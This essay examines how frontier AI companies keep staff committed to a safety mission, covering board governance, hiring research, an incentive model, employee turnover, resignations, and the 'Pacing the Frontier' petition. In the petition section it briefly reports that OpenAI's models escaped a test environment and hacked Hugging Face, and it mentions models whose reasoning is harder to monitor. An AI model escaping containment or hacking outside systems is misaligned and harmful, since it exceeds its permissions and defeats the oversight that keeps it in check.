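A board is the usual check on a chief executive, but how well it works depends on who elects its members. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October 2026, before the share sale. The trust elected the directors for four of the seven seats, but one of those seats was empty, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie. If the trust's three directors had opposed a change to the Responsible Scaling Policy and the other three had supported it, Amodei could have decided the vote on a change he had helped propose. Directors don't have to vote in blocs like this, but an empty seat can cancel the trust's majority.

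The board must consult the trust about changes to the policy but does not need its consent. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can remove the directors it elects but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive. Williams and Freund add that both the board and the trust must approve a risk report if Anthropic goes ahead with a model partly because the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. The trust therefore has a say in the situation that Anthropic used to justify the February revision.

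The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, which partly addresses the worry about leaders' shares. But thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, employees have some power over the company's governance, which they can use to remove a safeguard or defend one. The trust's governing agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check all of its terms.

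OpenAI, by contrast, made 20 concessions in October 2025 to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who then agreed not to oppose its restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the result. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of the business, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk limits would allow. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it changes the business's mission, and must pay for any experts they need to assess the change.

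These powers are stronger than the trust's because state officials can enforce them. But all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business at the time, so they were largely supervising themselves. The attorneys general required a second independent director within a year, and the chair of the safety committee can't sit on both boards. Shareholders can also remove directors of the business by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months.

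The agreement is also relevant to Altman's principles. The attorneys general required the business to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called this a key concession. OpenAI would therefore take a legal risk if it openly abandoned the Charter. But Not For Private Gain argues that the promise to assist a rival won't legally bind the company unless OpenAI adds it to the certificate of incorporation. Altman's post also left the mission unchanged, so it probably did not trigger the 21-day notice. The strictest check protects the mission, which is one short sentence, but the Charter's more specific promises have less protection.

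Google's principles had no comparable protection. Two weeks after the revision, Senator Markey's office told Pichai in its *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions* (2025) that the company seemed to have reversed a key promise. Such a letter can embarrass a company but can't force it to restore the section it removed.

### Checks that companies could add

A notice period would be the simplest improvement. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so it need not give any notice. Thirty days' notice would give staff time to object while leaders could still change their minds. However, a draft may leak, and leaders may have to defend it before they have finished it. Companies also need to act at once when they discover a new danger, so the notice period should not apply to changes that make the rules stricter.

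Written reasons are even easier to provide, and research on goals at work suggests that people commit more readily to a decision when someone explains it. Useful reasons would include which promise the company is giving up, who decided, and what evidence would lead the company to restore it. A marked-up copy of the old text also helps. Anthropic lists one for several minor versions of its policy but none for version 3.0, a complete rewrite, where readers most needed help finding what had been removed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) does archive the safety goals the company has completed or changed, with the original wording and target date of each. Employees can use it to check whether the company met a goal or quietly made it easier.

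Comments from staff would give leaders information they lack. After Anthropic released version 3.0, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and the company corrected them five weeks later in version 3.1. Staff might have caught both before the release. They might also have warned the drafters that some colleagues believed the old promise was binding, so that Anthropic could address this in its announcement. But leaders would still be free to ignore the comments.

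Supermajority requirements have more force. If Anthropic needed two-thirds of a full board to weaken its policy, five of the seven directors would have to agree, including at least two of the trust's four, so any three directors could block the change. The rule would protect good promises, but also bad ones like the pause commitment that Karnofsky thought was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Requiring a supermajority of staff has the same drawback and would be slower. It makes most sense where staff ratified the original text.

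A company could reserve the stricter procedures for changes that weaken its promises to give something up. These changes can be hard to identify. Version 3.0 removed a commitment to pause but added regular risk reports, and Williams and Freund needed some time to decide whether they approved. Leaders will be tempted to call a weakening change a clarification. One remedy would be to let staff dispute that label. In a company of 1,000, for example, 100 signatures could be enough to send the change through the stricter procedures.

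## Hiring, growth and departures

Even if a company's mission never changes, the staff who agreed to it will gradually leave and be replaced. The company can keep the mission shared by hiring people who already believe in it or by persuading newcomers.

### Hiring people who already agree

*The People Make the Place* (Schneider, 1987) argues that an organisation's character comes from the kinds of people in it. It describes a cycle in which people apply to organisations that suit them, managers hire the applicants who seem to fit, and employees who turn out not to fit leave. The staff become more alike over time, even if nobody changes anyone's mind. Schneider and his colleagues later warned that this could make organisations inward-looking and slow to change.

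The first step in the cycle has the weakest support. *ASA Theory* (Billsberry, 2004) compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with the values of the companies' employees and managers, and of people looking for similar work. The applicants' values suited the type of work they wanted, but after allowing for this, Billsberry found no sign that they suited the particular company. An earlier test, *Do People Make the Place?*, offered people a choice between jobs at two organisations. Of the needs it measured, only the need for achievement differed between those who chose one organisation and those who chose the other.

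An AI company's mission is probably more distinctive than a utility's, and some former OpenAI employees said its mission was central to their decision to join. But a researcher who wants to train large models can do similar work at several companies, and may care more about the work than about which company it is for. Billsberry also thinks people tend to apply to organisations they already know. A company that recruits through its employees' friends may therefore get like-minded applicants who have never read its mission.

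Evidence on the rest of the cycle is mixed. In one study that Billsberry reviews, executives at American banks were more likely to leave if they differed from the rest of the top team in things like age, education and experience. In another, of 344 managers at four British organisations, senior managers were no closer to their organisation's typical personality than junior ones. If misfits had been leaving, the senior managers should have been closer. Neither study measured whether people shared a mission.

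Applicants can read the company's website before the interview, so asking whether they believe in the mission mostly tests their preparation. Interviewers learn more by asking when applicants last delayed or gave up something at work because of a risk, and then checking the story with a referee.

A company can also hire people who are too similar. Jackson and Chung (2008) report in *The People Make the Place Complicated* that differences among staff can increase conflict and turnover, but that studies also link them to more innovation and better strategic decisions. An AI company could require recruits to accept what it will give up for safety and still look for people who disagree about what the dangers are. Someone who has worked in aircraft safety may notice a problem that a team of machine-learning researchers would miss.

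### Persuading newcomers

Chatman (1991), in *Matching People and Organizations*, followed 171 new auditors at eight of the largest American accounting firms and compared their values with those of their employers. Recruits whose values matched the firm's when they arrived settled in faster. Those who experienced the most vigorous socialisation ended up fitting the firm better, socialisation being the process by which an organisation shapes newcomers' values and behaviour. The recruits who fitted best were more satisfied and stayed longer.

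Chatman found only "some support" for these conclusions. The firms also did not assign socialisation at random, so recruits who already liked the firm may have taken part more in its activities. The auditors were at the start of their careers, whereas a researcher who has worked at two other AI companies has probably formed a view of what safety requires and how far to trust executives who talk about it.

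Newcomers may also adopt their colleagues' values just to be accepted. Billsberry describes a study of an American women's college with a strong liberal tradition, where many students from conservative backgrounds took up liberal attitudes to win their classmates' approval. In Kelman's terms, this is closer to identification than to endorsement. The desire to be accepted can also work against a safety mission, because a careful engineer who joins a team that treats safety tests as a nuisance may start to see them that way too.

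Newcomers are more likely to form their own view of the mission if they have to argue about it. They don't need to have helped draft it, since Latham, Erez and Locke found that a good explanation can build about as much commitment as taking part. A company could give each newcomer half a day to work through a few past cases in which safety conflicted with a deadline. They would decide what the mission required before learning what the company had done, then read the log of objections from the original drafting and add their own. For a company that hires 1,500 people a year, this would take 750 working days annually.

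### What a shared mission is worth in pay

Mission match, the agreement between what a worker cares about and the employer's purpose, also affects how much a company has to pay. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models a worker on a project that can succeed or fail. Her effort, e, ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the chance of success. Effort reduces her payoff by e²/2, so each extra bit is harder than the last. She gets a fixed wage, plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. If she cares about the mission, success also gives her satisfaction worth θ.

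On top of her fixed wage, she can therefore expect to gain:

e(b + θ) − e²/2

A little more effort brings her a benefit of b + θ per unit and a burden of e per unit, so she does best at e = b + θ, where her net gain is (b + θ)²/2.

Suppose the mission is worth 0.4 to a worker. A bonus of 0.3 is then enough for an effort of 0.7. A worker who doesn't care about the mission would need a bonus of 0.7 to work as hard. The project succeeds 70% of the time in both cases, so the company expects to pay the first worker 0.21 and the second 0.49.

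Now suppose leaders weaken the mission and its value to her falls to 0.1. If her bonus stays the same, her effort drops to 0.4 and her gain from 0.245 to 0.08. A rival's offer worth 0.18 to her, measured in the same way, would not have tempted her before, but now she leaves unless the company raises her bonus to 0.5. The figures are illustrative:

| | Mission worth 0.4 | Mission worth 0.1 | Mission worth nothing |
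|---|---|---|---|
| Effort with a bonus of 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Her gain with a bonus of 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.08 | 0.045 |
| Bonus needed for an effort of 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Bonus needed to match an offer worth 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Bonus needed to match an offer worth 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

When a rival's offer sets her pay, the company must make up the whole fall in θ with money. If she has no good offer elsewhere, and the company values success more than she does, it profits most by making up half the fall and accepting less effort.

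The model also gives a financial argument for participation. Besley and Ghatak consider an employer and a worker who prefer different missions and can agree on one in advance. In their example, the employer does best by choosing a mission halfway between the two, and the worker then tries harder for a smaller bonus. They add that compromise works less well than wanting the same mission from the start. They also warn that an employer who might later drift from the mission will struggle to recruit people who care about it, and suggest appointing trustees to protect it. But well-matched staff can resist changes that the organisation needs.

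The model fits a safety mission imperfectly, because it assumes the worker and the employer both want the project to succeed. An engineer who believes AGI will benefit everyone may work harder to release the next model, and a company could mistake this effort for commitment to safety. The model may also overstate how well money can substitute for endorsement. A company can pay a bonus for a successful release, but it can't easily pay one for preventing a catastrophe, since nobody can tell who prevented it.

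### An experiment with campaign letters

The effect of mission match is hard to measure in ordinary workplaces because people choose their employers. Carpenter and Gong (2016), in *Motivating Agents*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to organisations whose missions they were known to like or dislike. The experiment, described in detail in an earlier version of the paper (Carpenter and Gong, 2013), took place at an American college during the 2012 presidential election. The researchers surveyed students about their politics and, about two weeks later, began inviting them to address envelopes and fill them with campaign letters to independent voters in Ohio. They randomly assigned each of the 207 participants to work for either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney.

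Everyone received $20 for 15 minutes' work, and some also got 50 cents or a dollar for each letter they finished. The average number of letters was:

| | Flat pay | Flat pay and a rate per letter | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own party | 14.65 | 16.57 | 13% |
| Opposing party | 6.33 | 11.75 | 86% |

Overall, students working for the candidate they supported finished 72% more letters than those working for the opposing candidate. Much of the difference came from students who refused to help the opposing candidate at all. Among those who finished at least one letter, the gap was 19%. Paying students by the letter recovered more than two-thirds of the output lost when they worked for the opposing candidate, as the model would predict.

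Few people at an AI company are likely to oppose its mission as strongly as a committed Democrat opposed Romney, but many more may not care about it. Carpenter and Gong also compared the two groups with students who had weak political preferences. Matched students produced roughly a quarter more than these students, and mismatched students produced 43% less. These figures suggest that a company gains something by hiring enthusiasts instead of indifferent people, but loses more by hiring opponents, such as a manager who thinks safety testing is a waste of time.

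The task lasted 15 minutes and its results were easy to count. Paying by the piece is much harder for safety work, where an engineer's most useful contribution in a month may be asking one awkward question.

Employers can also take advantage of workers who care. *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* reports laboratory experiments in which people worked harder when their effort raised money for a charity, even one somebody else had chosen. But employers who did not themselves care about the mission exploited this motivation. Staff at an AI company might reasonably ask whether executives who talk about the mission are also giving something up for it.

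### How growth dilutes the drafters

A company that drafts its mission with everyone's help can soon employ mostly people who had no part in it. If N₀ people took part, a fraction q of them leave each year, and the company has Nₜ staff after t years, then the drafters' share of the staff is:

N₀(1 − q)ᵗ / Nₜ

Suppose 500 people take part, 15% of them leave each year, and the company grows at a steady rate to 5,000 staff in three years. These figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular company:

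| Years since the drafting | Drafters still there | Total staff | Drafters' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| 1 | 425 | 1,077 | 39% |
| 2 | 361 | 2,321 | 16% |
| 3 | 307 | 5,000 | 6% |

The drafters' share of the staff shrinks mainly because the company grows. They would still make up only 10% of the staff if none of them had left, but 61% if the company had replaced those who left without growing. Better retention therefore can't keep their share high in a company growing this fast. Even if only 5% of the drafters left each year, their share would be under 9% after three years.

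The calculation also roughly indicates how often to reopen the text. At this rate of growth, the drafters become a minority after about nine months. In a company that grows by 20% a year with the same departure rate, they become a minority after about two years. Johnson & Johnson waited more than 30 years before it challenged its Credo.

The drafters' share measures participation and doesn't directly measure endorsement, since a newcomer may believe in the mission more firmly than someone who attended the drafting sessions. The drafters may also have influence out of proportion to their number. If each of the 307 led a team of about 15 newcomers, everyone in the company would work with somebody who remembered why the mission was worded as it is. Zohar and Luria's research on supervisors suggests this could matter a lot, provided those team leaders still act on the mission.

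### Tenure and pay at AI companies

There is little public data on how long people stay at frontier AI companies, but David Robinson's essay about his resignation from OpenAI gives some indication. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company".

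If Robinson is right, OpenAI has replaced or added so many staff that hardly anyone there now could have commented on the Charter. He joined in about spring 2023, five years after OpenAI published it. Most current employees would also have arrived after the staff letter of November 2023. His remark in an essay is weaker evidence than a table of joining dates, and it doesn't distinguish growth from departures. Either would make someone with three and a half years' service one of the longest-serving employees, but only departures would suggest that people are unhappy.

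Pay gives researchers plenty of reason to move. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the bidding of 2025 gave the most sought-after researchers enormous leverage over their employers. In Besley and Ghatak's model, a better outside offer raises the bonus an employer must pay, but the mission still saves the employer the same amount. When offers reach hundreds of millions of dollars, that saving may be small by comparison, so a company that relies on its mission to keep people could still lose them.

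Shares can also keep people who no longer agree with the company. Employees usually receive them in stages and lose any that have not yet vested (become theirs to keep) if they leave. Curi lists favourable vesting terms among top researchers' perks. High retention is weak evidence of endorsement, because a disillusioned employee may be waiting for the next vesting date. Leaving shortly before that date is better evidence of sincere reasons. Business Standard's *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (2026) says that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety that September, reportedly left about two months before his shares were due to vest.

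A company could learn more from its own records by counting people who leave for a rival separately from those who leave for safety work elsewhere, and by checking whether departures rise just after vesting dates. It could also compare staff who joined before each change to the mission with those who joined after it.

### Anthropic after its flotation

Anthropic's early staff were largely people who already believed AI could be dangerous. Seven former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Most early recruits came from the AI safety community, and many were involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

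Five years later Anthropic has more than 5,000 staff, and the founders make up about one in 750 of them. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, but its value later fell towards $1 trillion. On the morning of the flotation, its president, Daniela Amodei, described its culture as "safety-first". Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep that culture as it grew. Some people now question whether the culture can survive in a publicly traded company, or whether Anthropic has already betrayed its founding principles.

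An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful, and that it remained true to its vision. The reply doesn't address how growth has affected the staff. Five people's impressions aren't enough to establish that either, especially as at least three of them had left. Anthropic could answer the doubts more directly by publishing a staff survey showing whether people hired in 2026 were as willing to delay a release as those hired in 2022.

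Anthropic's original source of recruits may also be shrinking. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community", and that many researchers he knew considered it the most dangerous company of all. Adler speaks only for himself and people he knows, but if his view is common, fewer people who worry about AI will apply, and Anthropic will have to persuade more of its new hires to share its mission after they join.

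Going public could affect the staff in opposite ways. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reports that it made many employees millionaires and some billionaires. Once they can sell their shares, those who stayed for the money can leave, and those who remain are more likely to care about the work. Wealthy employees can also afford to resign over a principle. But a famous public company attracts people who mainly want a good job, and staff who own stock can see every day how a delayed release affects the share price.

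### Whether mobility weakens a mission

Researchers who can easily find another job make a mission harder to maintain, but they also give leaders more reason to listen to them. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. In the model, leaders who weaken the mission must either pay more to everyone who cared about it or lose them. If those researchers had nowhere else to go, their threat to leave wouldn't be believable, and the company could change the mission without raising their pay.

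However, only a small group has this power. Companies will go to great lengths to keep a hard-to-replace researcher, but they can replace a recruiter or a junior engineer within weeks. The researchers who are hardest to replace may also have no particular interest in safety. Staff can use the same power for other ends. In 2023, OpenAI staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which brought back the chief executive but did nothing to enforce the Charter.

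Employees also lose the leverage of threatening to leave once they actually leave. Schneider's cycle predicts that employees who fit badly will go, so if a company becomes less careful, its most careful staff will tend to leave first. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object to releasing a model that had failed a safety test. If ten of the 30 resign and only one of their replacements would object, the number falls to 21 without anyone changing their mind. A manager who wants to ignore a failed test will then face less opposition.

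The effect of a departure also depends on where the person goes. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an outside evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier AI company, not just Anthropic, to spend too little on safety. Because he planned to keep working on the same dangers, his departure was a loss to Anthropic's safety team but not necessarily to the company's stated purpose. A safety researcher who leaves to build more capable models at a rival does less for that purpose.

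The ability to leave helps a mission most when staff mostly choose to stay and leaders know what would make them go. This takes some coordination, because if twenty researchers each resign quietly over the same broken promise, it may look like ordinary turnover. If they tell the board in advance that they will leave if it breaks the promise, the board has a reason to keep it.

### Leaving or staying

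On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to quit. He argued in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to release. He rejected the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that only it would use the technology responsibly. He also did not expect governments to regulate in time.

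Bengio also said that motivated reasoning had led him to play down colleagues' warnings for years, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. The same bias can affect people who judge an AI company while working for it. Someone with unvested shares, interesting problems and friends on the team has many reasons to conclude that staying is right, and may sincerely believe they are staying only for the mission.

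Bengio also has an interest in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and told readers that it and similar organisations lack time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. His argument may still be right, but people who leave would be joining a much smaller effort that has not yet shown it can produce what it promises.

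Bengio acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. A safety researcher inside a company can test a model before its release, using equipment that few outsiders could afford. She may be the only person in a meeting who asks about a failed test. Safety jobs often need years of experience, so if she left, the company might replace her with someone less able or leave the job empty. If a company is going to build a very powerful system whatever she does, she may prefer that it employs people who worry about the result.

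Each of these arguments depends on what the employee does. Someone who runs safety tests and can get a release postponed has a good case for staying. The case is much weaker for someone who mainly works on making the next model more capable, however much they worry about it in private. Safety work can speed up the race too, since customers will pay more for a model that behaves well. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues at Anthropic who had accepted that the race was happening and simply tried to do their own part as safely as possible. If Coxon is right, some of them are no longer using the influence that is supposed to justify staying.

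Before a vesting date or a promotion is at stake, an employee who is unsure could decide what would make her leave. She might write down that she will go if the company releases a model that has failed a required test and refuses to explain why, then give a copy to a colleague she trusts. The colleague can hold her to it later if she is tempted to play down the failure. The company could help by letting staff who resign over a documented breach of the mission keep the shares due to vest that year. Some people would try to abuse this rule, so an independent panel would have to judge each claim. But people with honest reasons to resign would lose less money by doing so, and leaders would know that their critics were no longer staying for the money alone.

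## Staff who dissent in the name of the mission

Employees who stay at an AI company can still object, in private or in public, when they think it is failing its mission. Leaders may see this as disloyal. But people rarely take risks to defend a text they don't care about, so open dissent could be evidence that staff endorse the mission. The argument depends on four premises:

- Dissent costs the dissenter something, such as a promotion, colleagues' goodwill or a job.
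- People accept that cost only for something they care about.
- What they care about is the company's safety mission and not some other aim.
- If the conclusion is about the whole staff, those who speak up resemble those who stay silent.

Any of these can fail. An engineer takes a risk when she criticises a launch in front of the manager who decides her bonus, but almost none when she signs a petition that the chief executive has also signed. Dissent can even help a researcher who wants to become better known. A lack of dissent also isn't evidence of indifference, because Carla, the engineer who endorses her company's mission, would have little to object to while the company kept to it.

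### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how people respond when an organisation they belong to or buy from gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Exit is usually simpler, but managers don't learn from it what went wrong. They do learn this from voice, but speaking up takes effort and may achieve nothing.

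Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed inefficient even though lorries competed with it. The customers with the most to complain about switched to lorries, but losing their fares put little pressure on the railway to improve because it could count on public money. Resignations similarly put little pressure on an AI company that can easily replace the researchers who leave.

Hirschman describes loyalty as an attachment that makes people put off leaving and voice their objections first. This is the best theoretical support for treating dissent as evidence of endorsement, because it predicts that attached members will complain when others would leave. But staff who complain may be attached to their colleagues or to a founder they admire rather than to the mission.

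Loyal critics can also lose their influence. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, which eased the dissenters' consciences and made their objections predictable and easy to discount. An AI company could treat a well-known internal critic the same way, and even cite the critic as proof of its openness.

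Hirschman also saw that nobody can fully exit an organisation whose output affects everybody. A researcher who leaves an AI company is still affected by its models, so she has a reason to resign publicly and keep criticising the company from outside.

### Psychological safety

Whether staff speak up also depends on what they expect to happen if they do. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, defined psychological safety in 1999 as a team's shared belief that it is safe to take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or questioning the boss.

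The idea came from a puzzling result in Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She wanted to know whether better-led hospital teams made fewer medication errors. She surveyed staff in eight units at two hospitals about their managers and teamwork, while nurse investigators tracked errors for about six months. The units with better-rated managers had more recorded errors. An assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then observed the units and interviewed their staff. For the most part, the units that seemed most open also had the most recorded errors. Edmondson concluded that nurses in those units were probably more willing to report errors, not more careless.

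Eight units is a small sample, and nobody could count the errors that stayed hidden, but the same problem arises with dissent. If staff at one AI company object to three launches a year and staff at another object to 30, the first company may have better launches, or its staff may be more afraid to object.

Psychological safety also makes dissent weaker evidence that staff endorse the mission, because an objection made without risk shows less about what the objector would give up for it. A company should still prefer that people can object safely, since managers then learn more about its problems, and it needs to hear about a failed test more than it needs proof of anyone's sincerity.

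### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed the previous week that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Society might then need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

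Support grew quickly. On the day of publication, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported more than 1,000 signatures, and *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) soon reported more than 1,100. On 29 July the total rose from 1,171 to at least 1,224. By around September it was 1,386, according to a post by Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher and signatory. By comparison, a June 2024 open letter asking AI companies for more transparency and a culture of criticism had 13 signatories, according to The Spokesman-Review.

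Many of the signatories were executives. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of his co-founders, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon.

OpenAI and Anthropic both responded warmly to the employees' petition, in statements quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. OpenAI said AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the need for tools for pacing development. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely,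 and Meta declined to comment.

On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn profiles can be out of date. The totals also include accountants and recruiters who may never have seen the petition, so the share among researchers was probably higher. Wang guessed that 8–10% of all staff at frontier AI companies had signed by the time of her post. That would imply about 14,000 to 17,000 staff, well below the 26,259 Trask found at three companies. On either estimate, about 90% or more of staff did not sign. Some may have disagreed with the petition, while others may not have heard of it or may have worried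 about their jobs.

The share was highest at Anthropic, where signing was probably least risky because Amodei, the chief executive, had signed and the company supported the petition. Some staff may have signed because they admire Amodei, which Kelman would call identification. The petition is good evidence that many staff and their leaders have the same worry, though it doesn't show much about what any of them would sacrifice.

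### Whether the statement is a shared mission

*Pacing the Frontier* is incomplete as a safety mission. Its signatories agreed that the world should be able to slow AI down, but they didn't commit themselves or their employers to giving anything up. They also didn't say what should trigger a slowdown or who would decide. Even OpenAI's flexible Charter gives a typical condition for helping a rival. The statement is still unusual because it came from staff at competing companies.

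The petition also allowed only limited participation. Employees circulated it before publishing it, and their colleagues could sign or not, so it counted only those in favour. At least 76 signatories added personal comments, which show how much their views differed. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote of a "deadly race" that the world must coordinate to slow down. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

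The careful wording allowed all of them to sign. thezvi credits the drafters with asking for preparation instead of immediate action, choosing "pacing" over words like "pause", and leaving out the full extent of the danger. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that many of the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. They would presumably have refused to sign a demand for one, and some of the executives whose names attracted attention might have refused too.

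But the wording also allowed companies to agree without changing anything. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported three weeks later that the companies had settled on "pacing" as a "more anodyne term". By then OpenAI had paused some of its work, but neither it nor Anthropic was stopping. The caution did not prevent misunderstanding either, since Gold's headline was that staff were calling for a slowdown.

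The organisers could have learned more by asking signatories an optional question, such as whether they would support delaying their employer's next model by three months if two competitors did the same. Fewer people would probably have said yes, but their answers would have been better evidence of a shared mission.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as writing that at OpenAI "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

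He therefore objected mainly to Anthropic's strategy, not its aim. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast competitors, but he feared the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

Coxon gave up unvested Anthropic shares when he left, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic had persuaded him of its mission, because he had been there for only four months and may already have been concerned about safety when he joined.

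Many colleagues agreed with him. "It's what we've all been saying," one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, according to The Irish Times. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, wrote publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the risk from current models was low and that he believed "Anthropic is trying its best". Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke out. Julie Steele, an OpenAI safety researcher, called for AI companies to slow down.

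Hubinger shared much of Coxon's fear, but he trusted his employer and spoke up while staying, whereas Coxon left. People who endorse the same aim can therefore disagree about whether to leave, and the choice alone doesn't show who endorses it more firmly.

### Dissent in the name of a different mission

Some dissenters want their company to pursue an aim it never adopted, or one it has dropped. Andrias's *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* describes how more than 600 Google employees asked Sundar Pichai in April 2026 to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They feared that the military would use Google's AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google DeepMind's British staff then voted to unionise, the first such vote at a frontier AI company, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. One staff member told The Guardian that they were particularly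 driven by reports of a coming Pentagon deal. Google made the deal, which allows the Pentagon to use Google's AI in classified work for any lawful purpose.

It isn't clear whether these employees were defending Google DeepMind's mission. A pacifist and a former army officer could both want AI to benefit humanity, as the mission promises, and still disagree about weapons. The protest is evidence that the staff had strong values, but not that they shared the company's. They would have had a stronger case before Google dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025.

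Andrias argues that many people who work in technology chose their careers partly because they believe technology can benefit society, and that they feel betrayed when employers violate that belief. A vague mission makes this more likely, because staff with different hopes can each assume the company agrees with them. Leaders could ask a dissenter which sentence of the mission the company has broken, to learn which mission she is defending. If she can't name one, she may still be right, but she is asking the company to change its mission.

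### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Two days after Coxon resigned, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to create stronger safeguards and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin encouraged people who kept their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

Staff can dissent more safely as a group because managers can't single out one critic as easily. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that AI researchers wouldn't need a formal union for this. American labour law protects "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over their working conditions. Some safety demands, such as whistleblower protection and enough staff for safety teams, are also about working conditions. Others, such as delaying a model, might not be protected, though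 a company would still be reluctant to fire dozens of researchers it would struggle to replace. The law also excludes supervisors, so a senior researcher who runs a team might have no protection.

The article also proposes a way to deal with competition. Suppose OpenAI told its researchers to build a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor, because Anthropic would otherwise do it first. OpenAI's researchers could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would also refuse to build one. According to Astral Codex Ten, such agreements would attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between the companies. Two people told The New York Times, in the article that The Irish Times republished, that the companies feared such scrutiny.

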